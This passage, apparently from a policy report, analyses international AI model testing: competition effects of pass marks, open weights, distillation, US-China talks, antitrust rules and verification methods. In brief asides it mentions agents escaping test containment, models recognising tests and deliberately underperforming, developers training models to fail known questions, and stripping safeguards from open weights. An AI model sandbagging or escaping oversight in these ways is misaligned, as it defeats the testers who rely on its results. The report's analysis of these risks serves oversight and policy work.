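In the game, an untested model harms both states equally, but cyberattacks could harm one state more than the other. If a government expects most of the attacks to hit other countries, its own h is low, and it will skip a test that it would insist on if its own hospitals were the likely targets.

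## Would common tests favour those already ahead?

The same test can burden some developers more than others. Large companies can spread the expense over more sales, and companies that help set the pass mark can fit it to their own products. Strict tests are also hardest on developers who publish their models' weights, and many of the strongest such developers are Chinese. Broad access to models, however, helps developers who are behind, because they can copy a good deal from any model they can use.

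### What testing costs a newcomer

Much of the cost of testing is fixed. Suppose a test programme costs $20 million a year in staff, computing power and outside evaluators. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing, while one with $500 million would spend 4 per cent.

Getting evaluators' time and waiting for results are probably bigger problems for newcomers than the cost of testing. Outside evaluators are scarce, so a newcomer has to compete with Google and OpenAI for their time. Delay also hurts newcomers more than established companies, which can keep selling their last model while testers examine the next one. A company with only one model has nothing to sell until testing ends.

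The usual way to protect small companies is to exempt those below a threshold, such as California's revenue threshold or the revenue and research-spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework. These exemptions spare most start-ups, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, and a company that grows past the threshold takes on all the heavier duties at once. If a government paid for the tests, or charged developers in proportion to their revenue, it could test small companies' strongest models without driving those companies out of the market.

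### Who writes the pass mark

AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a rival's model clears it. This can happen without bad faith, because developers know their own safeguards best and will tend to propose tests on which those safeguards do well.

Which developers pass can depend on how a rule is worded. If every model had to run behind classifiers that block dangerous requests, Anthropic would comply at once. A developer that relied on training its model to refuse would have to build a new system, and one that published its model's weights could not comply. If the rule instead required that a skilled attacker be unable to obtain working attack code within a set number of hours, each developer could find its own way to comply.

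Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez also has an interest in the rules. Large developers do not always propose rules that favour them. Anthropic, for example, has recommended a computing threshold that might cover more of its own models than of its competitors'.

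Regulators need the companies' knowledge. One workable arrangement would be for developers to submit test tasks and evidence while people with no commercial interest set the pass mark. This is harder between states, because national testers answer to their own governments and countries without a developer have few testers to send.

### Provos's moat

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, the security engineer Niels Provos (2026) argues that Anthropic's framework would protect Anthropic. He says safety becomes a moat, business slang for an advantage that keeps rivals out, when the law requires every developer to have the apparatus that an incumbent has already built. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators, so a legal duty to have them would turn its overheads into an advantage.

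He does not think exemptions are enough. A start-up could experiment freely below the threshold, but the rules would apply to it just as it became a credible competitor. The framework's test of $1 billion in yearly research spending could also cover a laboratory that had not yet earned anything.

He suspects that the real pressure on Anthropic is price. In July, Z.ai, the international name of the Chinese developer Zhipu, charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5. An office that sent a billion tokens a month and received 200 million would pay about $2,300 for GLM-5.2 and $20,000 for Fable 5. Any rule that delayed the cheaper model would be worth a lot to the company selling the more expensive one, whatever its motives.

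Provos also doubts that such a gate would stop attackers. He used his own open-source software and weaker models, including the open-weight GLM-5.1, to reproduce the kind of vulnerability findings that had made Mythos famous. He then had GLM-5.2 complete an escape from QEMU, a program that runs one computer inside another. If anyone can download models with these abilities, an American gate restrains only people who obey American law. He would rather harden computer systems, for example by blocking unapproved outgoing connections, and control the physical steps needed to turn a model's advice into a weapon.

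Provos's cyber evidence is a strong argument against a gate in one country, but a weaker one against common tests, which Chinese developers would also take. However, he thinks distrust of Washington makes agreement on American rules unlikely.

Provos relies for biology on a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work. Of those with frontier models, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. If the two groups were about equal in size, these figures represent four and five people, far too few to show that models make no difference. The models also dated from mid-2025, and Provos accepts that newer ones may change the result.

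The cost alone would not keep out the challengers he has in mind. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research could pay for the illustrative $20 million programme with 2 per cent of that budget. Delay and officials' discretion look like more serious barriers.

### Third Way's attempt to protect competition

Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, proposes a mandatory test in *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026). Models that fail would stay off the market, but the process should not be so onerous that it deters responsible competitors. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, and the public would see as much of the reasoning as practical.

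Common tests would protect rivals mostly by treating them equally, which Sexton found the US government failed to do when it shut down Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5. Applying the same test to both models, on the same evidence, would give a company's friends or enemies in government less influence over the decision.

Sexton suggests that CAISI, whose budget he puts at $15 million, could do the testing if Congress gave it at least $100 million a year. Alternatively, he suggests, the government could license private auditors, as the proposed FRONTIER Act would. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton worries that auditors paid by the laboratories could approve models without proper scrutiny, and notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether to block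 a model.

The proposal sets neither a limit on the cost of testing nor a deadline for the testers, and these matter most to a newcomer. It also protects competition between companies better than competition between states. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get each model first. American intelligence agencies would contribute classified evidence, so a Chinese or French developer that failed might never learn why.

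### Why a strict test weighs most on open weights

Testers have to judge an open-weight model largely by what it could do without safeguards, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights and nobody can recall the copies. The same pass mark could therefore admit a hosted model and exclude an open-weight one that was no better at hacking.

Such a rule would exclude serious competitors. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 led all open-weight models on a test of business documents introduced in June, and came third overall, behind Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Its rank slightly overstates its strength, since the usual formula for such ratings implies that graders would prefer Fable 5's document to GLM-5.2's about 86 per cent of the time.

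Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that openness brings security through broad participation, sharing and oversight, according to a staff memo described in Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. He has commercial and national reasons to hold this view. Zhipu began with state backing, Tang says AI should serve national strategic purposes, and the company had announced a $4 billion share sale.

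After a break-in at Hugging Face in July, the platform's security staff had more than 17,000 attack records to analyse. Commercial closed models refused the work because the logs contained real attack code and credentials. According to Zhipu's account, relayed in IT之家's *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署、随时调用* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the sensitive data inside the company, and finished in hours a job that might have taken days.

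Open models give attackers the same freedom. Criminals used to buy jailbreaks, stolen access keys or purpose-built malicious models from one another. A threat analyst told Axios that they can now download GLM-5.2 and build such tools themselves (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). A researcher quoted in the same article found that many of the AI-written attacks seen so far were not very good. That was in June, and the finding will be less reassuring as open models improve.

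Zhipu has since partly addressed its critics' concerns. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, it planned to hold back the weights for up to two weeks to make offensive use harder, and limited the most sensitive attack functions to verified users. Inc. Russia reports that no Chinese developer had previously cited safety as the reason for a delay. Zhipu said the model beat Mythos 5 at finding and confirming vulnerabilities but trailed it at exploiting them.

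Testers could reduce the burden on developers of open models by assessing only what a new set of weights adds to those anyone can already download. A follower that matched an existing open model would pass. If a model would give the public a new and dangerous ability, its developer could offer it only as a hosted service, without releasing the weights, until defenders had caught up. This approach would be easier on followers than on leaders, but one careless release would lower the standard for every later model.

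### How access lets followers copy

A follower distils a stronger model by sending it many questions, recording the answers (and, where it can, the reasoning behind them), and training its own model to produce similar text. This saves the follower much of the research and trial and error that went into the stronger model.

The raw material, model output, is cheap. A billion output tokens cost $50,000 at Fable 5's list price. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw 16 million exchanges from Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily produce.

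On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and say the companies hid their location by using grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

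China rejected the accusation. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop "smearing China" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation*. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg.

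The advisory is unusually specific, but it has weak points. It says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes, awareness doesn't mean the government directed them. Some dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both American models came out later that year. Updates to the Chinese models might explain this.

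Fable 5 was on public sale for only about three weeks before Provos wrote about Kimi K3 on 18 July. Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers late in Kimi K3's training, but those answers can hardly explain the whole model.

Because of distillation, a rule of broad access narrows the gap between leading states and those behind them. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap" between American companies and their followers. Followers that depend on distillation still need a leader's models to copy. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also expects the benefit to fade as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal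 AI secrets* (2026).

This copying happened even though Anthropic and OpenAI were absent from the Chinese market. A testing agreement that widened access might therefore add less to it than American officials fear. Members could also promise to police distillation, though Lim and Kok note that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

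The American countermeasures could interfere with foreign safety testing. The agencies advise developers to watch for round-the-clock use and for new accounts that quickly reach their limits, and to alter the answers they give suspects without telling them. A foreign institute running thousands of automated tests would look much the same. Unless it registered with the developer first, it could unknowingly certify a deliberately weakened model.

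### The same model on unequal computers

Even a state with full access to a model can run only as many copies as its chips allow. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000, and the other six G7 countries 79,000 combined, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025).

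If the United States, China and the other G7 countries all received the same model, American operators could run about 14 copies for every one in the other G7 countries, and Chinese operators about three. This difference matters more now that companies use large teams of AI agents for research. Equal access could widen the gap between countries, because the country with the most chips would get the most research out of the shared model.

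Training a single model is less of an obstacle. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the 79,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 37 days. The American chips could do it in less than three days. But using all 79,000 chips for the run would leave none for the experiments that come before a good training run, or for serving users afterwards.

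### States with no frontier developer

Common tests give these states a useful guarantee of quality, but the models still belong to someone else. Abecassis and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates. A country that adopts American or Chinese models exposes its data to a foreign provider that can raise prices or withdraw the service, while a country that doesn't adopt them falls behind in its economy and defence. They warned seven months before the June directive that access could be cut off completely.

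They think open weights offer only a partial escape, because security agencies are likely to push to end such releases once the models become dangerous enough. National champions would be expensive and would duplicate each other's work. They propose that middle-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier models together, much as European countries did with Airbus.

The partners would pool computing power, researchers and specialist data. The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. If each chip were equal to an H100, the five would hold about half as many chips as the United States had in October 2025, though American companies will have added many more by 2027.

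Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This makes the case for talent look stronger than it is, because the count includes people who left for California years ago and may have no wish to return.

Costs are also uncertain. The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from relatively small training runs, which suggests that a partnership might need less money for training. It would still have to pay for research, and keep paying as frontier models improved.

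A joint model could be worth building even if it stayed some months behind the leading models. The US government could not cut off the member countries' access to it, and they would bring testers who had worked on a large model of their own to any negotiation over a pass mark. The members would also have to agree on who controlled the model, which would be hard even before any dispute over military use.

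### When rivals may agree on tests

Competition law limits what companies can agree among themselves. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing and plain agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

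Joint testing generally carries relatively little antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former enforcers see room for it under existing law. In 2014 the two US federal antitrust agencies said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to have a problem, provided that they did not share prices, output or business plans. Agreements on release dates or the pace of development are much riskier.

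The question became urgent in September, when Amodei called on the leading companies to slow frontier development together and asked for government help with antitrust law. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a limit on output. Companies are in a stronger legal position if they agree to invest jointly in safety research and keep their own timetables than if they agree to slow down.

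*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of a pause after a failed safety test, which differ mainly in who makes the decision.

| Arrangement | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| A company pauses by its own choice | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause if any member's model fails | Considerable risk of illegality *per se* |
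| Companies each promise the same auditor to pause if any of their models fails | Risky, but independence and fixed criteria could help to win the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

A safety motive is a poor defence against an antitrust claim in the United States. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would endanger the public. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Another points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Most of the experts the Chamber asked opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies.

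Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, went further and said that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry". OpenAI saw no need for a waiver, and Lehane said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

Restricted access can raise the same concern. According to an April analysis cited by AI Central, Project Glasswing might breach section 1 because its members shared technical information and received a model their competitors could not buy.

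Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, except where consumers share in the benefits, the restriction goes no further than necessary and enough competition remains. Huijts, a competition lawyer, thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not stop companies from entering the market or expanding. Under the European Commission's guidelines, standards are least likely to be a problem when anyone can help write them and nobody has to follow them. A pass mark that companies agree to make binding does not fit that description, so they would have to show that it qualified for the exception.

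Rivals therefore run fairly little legal risk by agreeing on how to measure hacking ability. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain score, they are restricting output, and their legal risk would be much lower if a government had imposed that limit by law.

New American guidance would help with the cases in between. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. But guidance affects only which cases the agencies pursue. Private businesses and individuals bring most American antitrust suits, and a developer shut out by a pass mark its rivals set could still sue them.

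## Could the United States and China check each other's models without exposing secrets?

The United States and China could check some things while revealing little, if each country tested its own models and the other confirmed the results after release. Letting a rival examine an unreleased model would reveal far more, and President Trump has said he does not want to open American AI to China. The two governments have so far agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to let the other test anything.

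### What the two governments have agreed

The current talks grew out of the Beijing summit in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said keeping the US lead was of the utmost importance, and thought Beijing wanted to talk because of it. *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters* (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the countries would start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

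Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Export controls on chips were not part of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Later that week in Washington, Trump and President Xi Jinping approved a channel for such alerts. They also created a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue can cover today's models.

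The channel has no published rules. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. An American agent that escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's servers would seem an obvious case, but no published rule requires the U.S. government to report it.

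Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides had already agreed on the alert channel, but the exchange on testing was only his expectation.

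Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention testing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader deal on safety management, but Xinhua's account does not mention one.

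### Two governments that fear losing ground

Trump explained his reluctance after the September summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, much longer than the lag UK AISI measured on cyber tasks. A government that believes its lead is large will also believe it has a lot to lose from a foreign test.

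In Shenzhen, Trump went further and rejected any global regulation that could control or hold back the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reports. A voluntary exchange of methods is compatible with both statements, but Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory or an international body that could block a release would not be.

Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A safety agreement signed alongside such restrictions can easily look like another one. One Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warned governments against using AI security as a blanket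 excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models and scientific contacts.

Safety findings have already become part of the rivalry. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. If both countries used a common testing method, each could at least repeat the other's test before acting on such an accusation.

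### Who would do the testing

Even if both presidents wanted joint tests, they would have trouble deciding whom to send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are not the people who can make binding decisions.

Among American agencies, CAISI has the most expertise, but it works with developers by voluntary agreement and cannot stop a release. The NSA has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first conversation with China. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations, although the Treasury has little experience with AI and his staff is small. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April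 2024. It knows a lot about such tests but is probably the office least free to explain them.

China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but its reviews mostly examine content. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad but cannot direct the security and industrial agencies. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), set up in 2025 as a network of existing institutions, tests no models itself, though several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate any technical work with CAISI.

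In an earlier attempt, US diplomats and White House officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on the channel's reliance on generalists, though a new president might well have dropped it anyway. Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one or two years.

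The United States and China could narrow the gap without a new agency. Each president could name one laboratory to run the tests and one official with authority to accept the other side's findings.

### What a foreign tester could learn

A test result is itself valuable. If Chinese testers learned in March that an unreleased American model could break into well-defended networks, their government could start strengthening its own networks months before the model came out. It would also know how hard to push its own developers.

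The parameters are worth more but are easier to protect, because testers don't need a copy of the file. If a secure testing site let out no more than one gigabyte a day, stealing a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take almost two years.

Outputs that carry more information than text can leak parts of a model much faster. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only the public interface and the word probabilities it returned. The final layer is a small fraction of a model and useless by itself, but it revealed the models' internal width, which OpenAI had not published.

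Testers with deeper access could learn how a developer trained its model by reading the training records and source code. The model's written-out reasoning would also be useful for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

Testers also find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which attackers can exploit until the developer fixes them. A foreign tester who found ten could report nine and keep one secret. A developer can protect itself by running the test on its own servers and recording every query.

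But those records would expose the tester's secrets. A question written by a weapons specialist can show what the specialist's government knows and which steps it considers difficult. Asia Society similarly explains that the American cyber benchmark is secret because a public threshold could reveal something about the country's own cyber operations. A developer that had seen the questions could also train its next model to do badly on them so that the model appears harmless.

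The United States has more to lose from mutual inspection than China does. The strongest Chinese models have mostly been open-weight, so American testers can study them on their own machines as soon as they come out. The leading American models are closed, so equal inspection rights would give China much information it cannot get now and give the United States rather little. Chinese researchers have argued, correctly, that a serious safety assessment requires access to the model, but Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily hear this as a demand for American technology.

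### Sharing methods but not results

Under the exchange Bessent described, the two governments could compare how they limit an agent's computing power, count its attempts or cut it off from the internet. Each would learn how the other tests models and, to some extent, which risks concern it, but not whether anyone had tested a particular model or what that model did in testing.

The two countries could start immediately, because much of the material is already public. China can read the Network's guidance, and American officials can read China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Advice on containing agents is probably the most useful addition, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can do damage in Shanghai. American companies and UK AISI learned a lot about containment from their accidents in the summer of 2026.

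A few methods are too sensitive to share. A technique that gets the best performance out of a model in a hacking test will also help a real attacker get more out of it.

Hacking tests are the easiest to compare, but Asia Society considers cyber an especially sensitive subject, given Chinese operations against American infrastructure and American complaints about stolen technology. It thinks biological and nuclear risks might be easier to discuss early on, since neither government wants such knowledge to reach third parties. The two governments could talk about how to organise tests for these risks without sharing the questions, and compare results only on hacking puzzles that anyone can download.

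### Each state tests its own models

Suppose CAISI tests American models and a Chinese laboratory tests Chinese ones under the same protocol, and each sends the other a report. Each developer's secrets stay in its own country, and the other government learns only what the report contains, which could be a full set of scores or a single pass-or-fail result.

The weakness is that the tester's own government wants the model to pass. The government might lie about the results, but it would be safer to test the model less thoroughly. In the Network's first exercise, even honest teams got different reading scores for the same model because they prompted it differently. A state that wanted a low hacking score could give the model plain instructions and few attempts, and nobody could prove it had acted in bad faith.

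A detailed protocol would rule out the crudest tricks, and random checks would catch many of the rest. If a test has 200 tasks and the home institute has falsified 20 of the results, the other state could rerun 30 tasks chosen at random and have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one false result. Random checks work best for tasks that a model either always or never solves. When an agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, some reruns will differ from the reported results even if nobody has cheated, so the checkers would have to compare success rates over many attempts.

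The two countries could begin testing each other's models on unclassified hacking tasks within months. Both have people who can run the tests, but CAISI would have to resume sharing its findings, and Beijing would have to decide which laboratory represents it.

### A neutral auditor

A tester from a third country could examine models from both sides and report only its verdict. Singapore is a plausible candidate, since it belongs to the Network alongside the United States and its national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. The two governments would not have to trust each other, but both would have to trust Singapore's testers with their companies' secrets.

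A shared auditor would concentrate the risk, because someone who broke into its computers or recruited one of its staff could obtain secrets from both countries at once. The auditor could reduce the potential damage by working on the developers' premises and taking nothing away, but it would then depend on each developer to show it the right model.

A neutral auditor also could test only for dangers that outside experts know how to test for, because neither government would give it classified questions about weapons. If the auditor passed a model that the NSA privately considered dangerous, the US government would follow the NSA's judgment.

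An American order like the June directive would also bar the auditor, because its staff would be foreign nationals. China's draft export controls might do the same when testers needed a restricted model itself. Both governments would have to write exemptions in advance.

An auditor could test open-weight models now without exposing secrets, since their weights are already public. Testing closed models is probably years away. No existing evaluator has the confidence of both governments. One compromise, borrowed from commercial arbitration, would be for each government to name an auditor and for both auditors to sign any certificate. This would make a biased pass unlikely, but the auditors might well deadlock.

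### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. An evaluator who works in a laboratory for months can follow a model through training and check that testers receive its strongest version. They may also notice if engineers change the model after it passes testing, or if the company is using a better one internally. A team that visits for a week would miss most of this.

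The arrangement also reveals the most, because the evaluator sees training methods, research plans and the pace of progress. The evaluator's nationality therefore matters a great deal. American evaluators at Anthropic would tell China only what they chose to put in a signed statement, but China would have to trust people who answer to Washington or were hired by an American company. Chinese evaluators at Anthropic would be more convincing to Beijing but unacceptable to Trump. Giving them access could also break American export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

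Fudenberg and Koh recommended evaluators inside companies because rivals then find out sooner if someone has broken an understanding to go slowly. Between states, this helps only if the evaluators' reports reach the other country. It might be enough for the institute to send a short standard statement confirming that it had tested the company's most capable model and that nobody had altered the model since.

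The United States is closer than China to being ready for such checks. Asia Society credits CAISI with pioneering close work between government testers and American laboratories, and it does not see the same depth of integration in China. Chinese developers appear to be on good terms with CnAISDA, but testers from its member organizations would still need the right to enter the developers' premises.

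### Proof that a test took place

Technical methods could replace some of this trust, for example by letting a developer prove that a specific model was given a specific test without showing anyone the model.

The developer first makes a fingerprint of the model's parameters using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single parameter changes the string completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The developer hands over the fingerprint before the test, which commits it to one version of the model.

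A test can run on a chip with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected area and signs a record of the program it ran. Nvidia has offered this feature since the H100. The developer sends in its parameters and the foreign tester sends in its questions, both encrypted, and only the score comes out. American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on the same idea for nuclear warheads in the 1990s, with a device that measured the plutonium behind a screen and showed inspectors a red or green light.

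Both sides would have to trust the chip. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. The United States would be unlikely to accept Huawei's chips instead. The chip's owner could also tamper with it. In October 2025 American researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the secret keys behind such signed records. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer testing in its own data centre would have. The server would therefore need to be somewhere both governments could guard.

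A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for a trusted chip. It shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without disclosing the private numbers used in it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports generating such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per question, a 1,000-question test would take more than ten days on one system. Frontier models are many times larger, and an agent in a hacking test may process millions of tokens, so this method suits short question-and-answer tests better than the tests governments care about most.

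Neither technique can show that the test was adequate. A model would receive a valid certificate even if it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or if its developer concealed a stronger model.

Sealing the test also makes mistakes harder to find. The teams in the Network's first exercise could explain their conflicting maths scores only because they saw one another's code and logs. If they had used a sealed machine that gave out only the scores, they would have known something was wrong but might never have found the cause. Testers could reduce the problem by rehearsing on an open-weight model and sharing every log before they run the sealed test on a closed model.

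Fingerprints are ready for use. Confidential computing could work for a trial at a jointly guarded site. Proofs for large agents need more research, which the two governments might be able to do together.

### What rivals can safely study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of safety research carry the least risk when the partners are adversaries. It looks at why states have cooperated on strategic technologies in the past and uses current American and Chinese work on AI as a case study. It then considers whether a joint project would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

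They conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. A better way to prove which model took a test does not make any model stronger, and both sides have to understand the method before they will believe its results. A protocol for reporting incidents discloses little until an incident occurs.

Jointly writing tests for dangerous abilities would do worse by the same criteria, because the partners would have to discuss what makes an attack succeed. The study therefore gives some support to Bessent's exchange of practices and to joint work on proofs, but much less to a shared set of test questions about weapons.

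A joint project on verification still carries some risk. Engineers who study how to seal a chip will learn how to break the seal, and they may not report every weakness they find. Working on openly sold hardware and publishing the results would limit the advantage of hiding weaknesses, since other researchers would be looking for the same ones.

### The least that mutual recognition needs

Exchanging methods cannot support mutual recognition, because it produces no evidence about any particular model. Embedded foreign evaluators would produce plenty of evidence, but they would learn more secrets than either government will accept. The least revealing arrangement that could work is for each state to test its own models and let the other check a sample after release. It would have four steps.

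1. Both institutes test the same published open-weight model and exchange all their logs. They correct their methods until their results agree within a stated margin.
2. Before a new model comes out, the institute in the developer's country runs the agreed tests on it and records the fingerprint of the parameters.
3. On the day of release, it sends the other state a certificate. The other state accepts the certificate provisionally.
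4. The other state reruns a random sample of the tasks. If the results do not match and nobody can explain why, it suspends recognition of that model and does its own tests.

| Information | What the other state receives |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass for each agreed danger, on the day of release |
| Exact scores | None |
| Test settings | All, including the number of attempts |
| Logs | Those for the sampled tasks |
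| Parameters | The fingerprint only, unless the developer publishes the weights |
| Training methods | None |
| Classified questions | None; each state keeps its own separate tests |

The certificate would have to describe the public version of the model, with its safeguards on. CAISI often tests versions with the safeguards removed, but a foreign institute could not repeat those tests through the public service, which might refuse the same hacking task. Each government would still measure the underlying abilities of its own closed models, but the other would not have that information.

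Chinese testers would also need access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, which the companies do not offer in mainland China. Washington could allow one registered institute to hold an account, with a cap on queries to prevent distillation. The institute would see only what a paying customer in Singapore can already see, so this would be a small exception to Trump's refusal to open American AI to China. The fingerprint would be of limited help here, because a user of a hosted service cannot tell which file is running on the company's servers. Confirming that would require signed records from the company's chips or an evaluator on the premises.

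A check after release comes too late for open weights. A developer that is about to publish its weights loses very little by giving them to foreign testers a week or two early, and Zhipu planned a delay of up to two weeks for GLM-5.3 anyway. American testers could use such a delay to rerun the sample before the weights came out, then compare the fingerprint with the published file.
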